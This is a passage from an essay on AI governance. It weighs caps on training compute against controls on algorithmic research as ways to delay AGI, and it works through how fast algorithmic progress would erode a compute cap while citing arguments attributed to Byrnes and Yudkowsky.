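In the inequality C ≥ R(K), limits on clusters hold down C, and limits on research stop R from falling. Suppose governments cap training runs at a hundredth of the compute that AGI would require with present methods. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the requirement falls to the cap in a little over four years. At tenfold a year this takes two years, and at 1.57-fold about ten. If Byrnes is right about gaming processors, a single discovery could make the cap useless at once. Limits on research alone would also fail, because companies could keep enlarging the models they already know how to build. The restrictions on chips address Yudkowsky's old objection that laptops soon catch up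 with supercomputers.

Someone who takes the compute-centric view has less need for the second half of the proposal. If σ is well below 1, researchers with small computers soon run out of useful experiments, so a limit on clusters also slows the growth of knowledge. If σ is high, they can continue with little trouble, and a cap might even push them to look for methods that work on small machines. A government that limited only computers could then encourage the discovery it feared most.

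The research controls would be much harder to enforce. A large cluster needs a building, a power supply and thousands of chips from a few manufacturers, while a new learning algorithm may need only one person with a desktop computer. Byrnes would like AGI to come later, but he thinks governments are so unlikely to stop people from experimenting with toy models and publishing the results that the idea is not worth discussing. He also complains that campaigns against language models help the researchers he fears most, who can present their own work as the safer alternative. The draft treaty covers those researchers, but inspectors would have to find them before they succeed. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch once the method is known.
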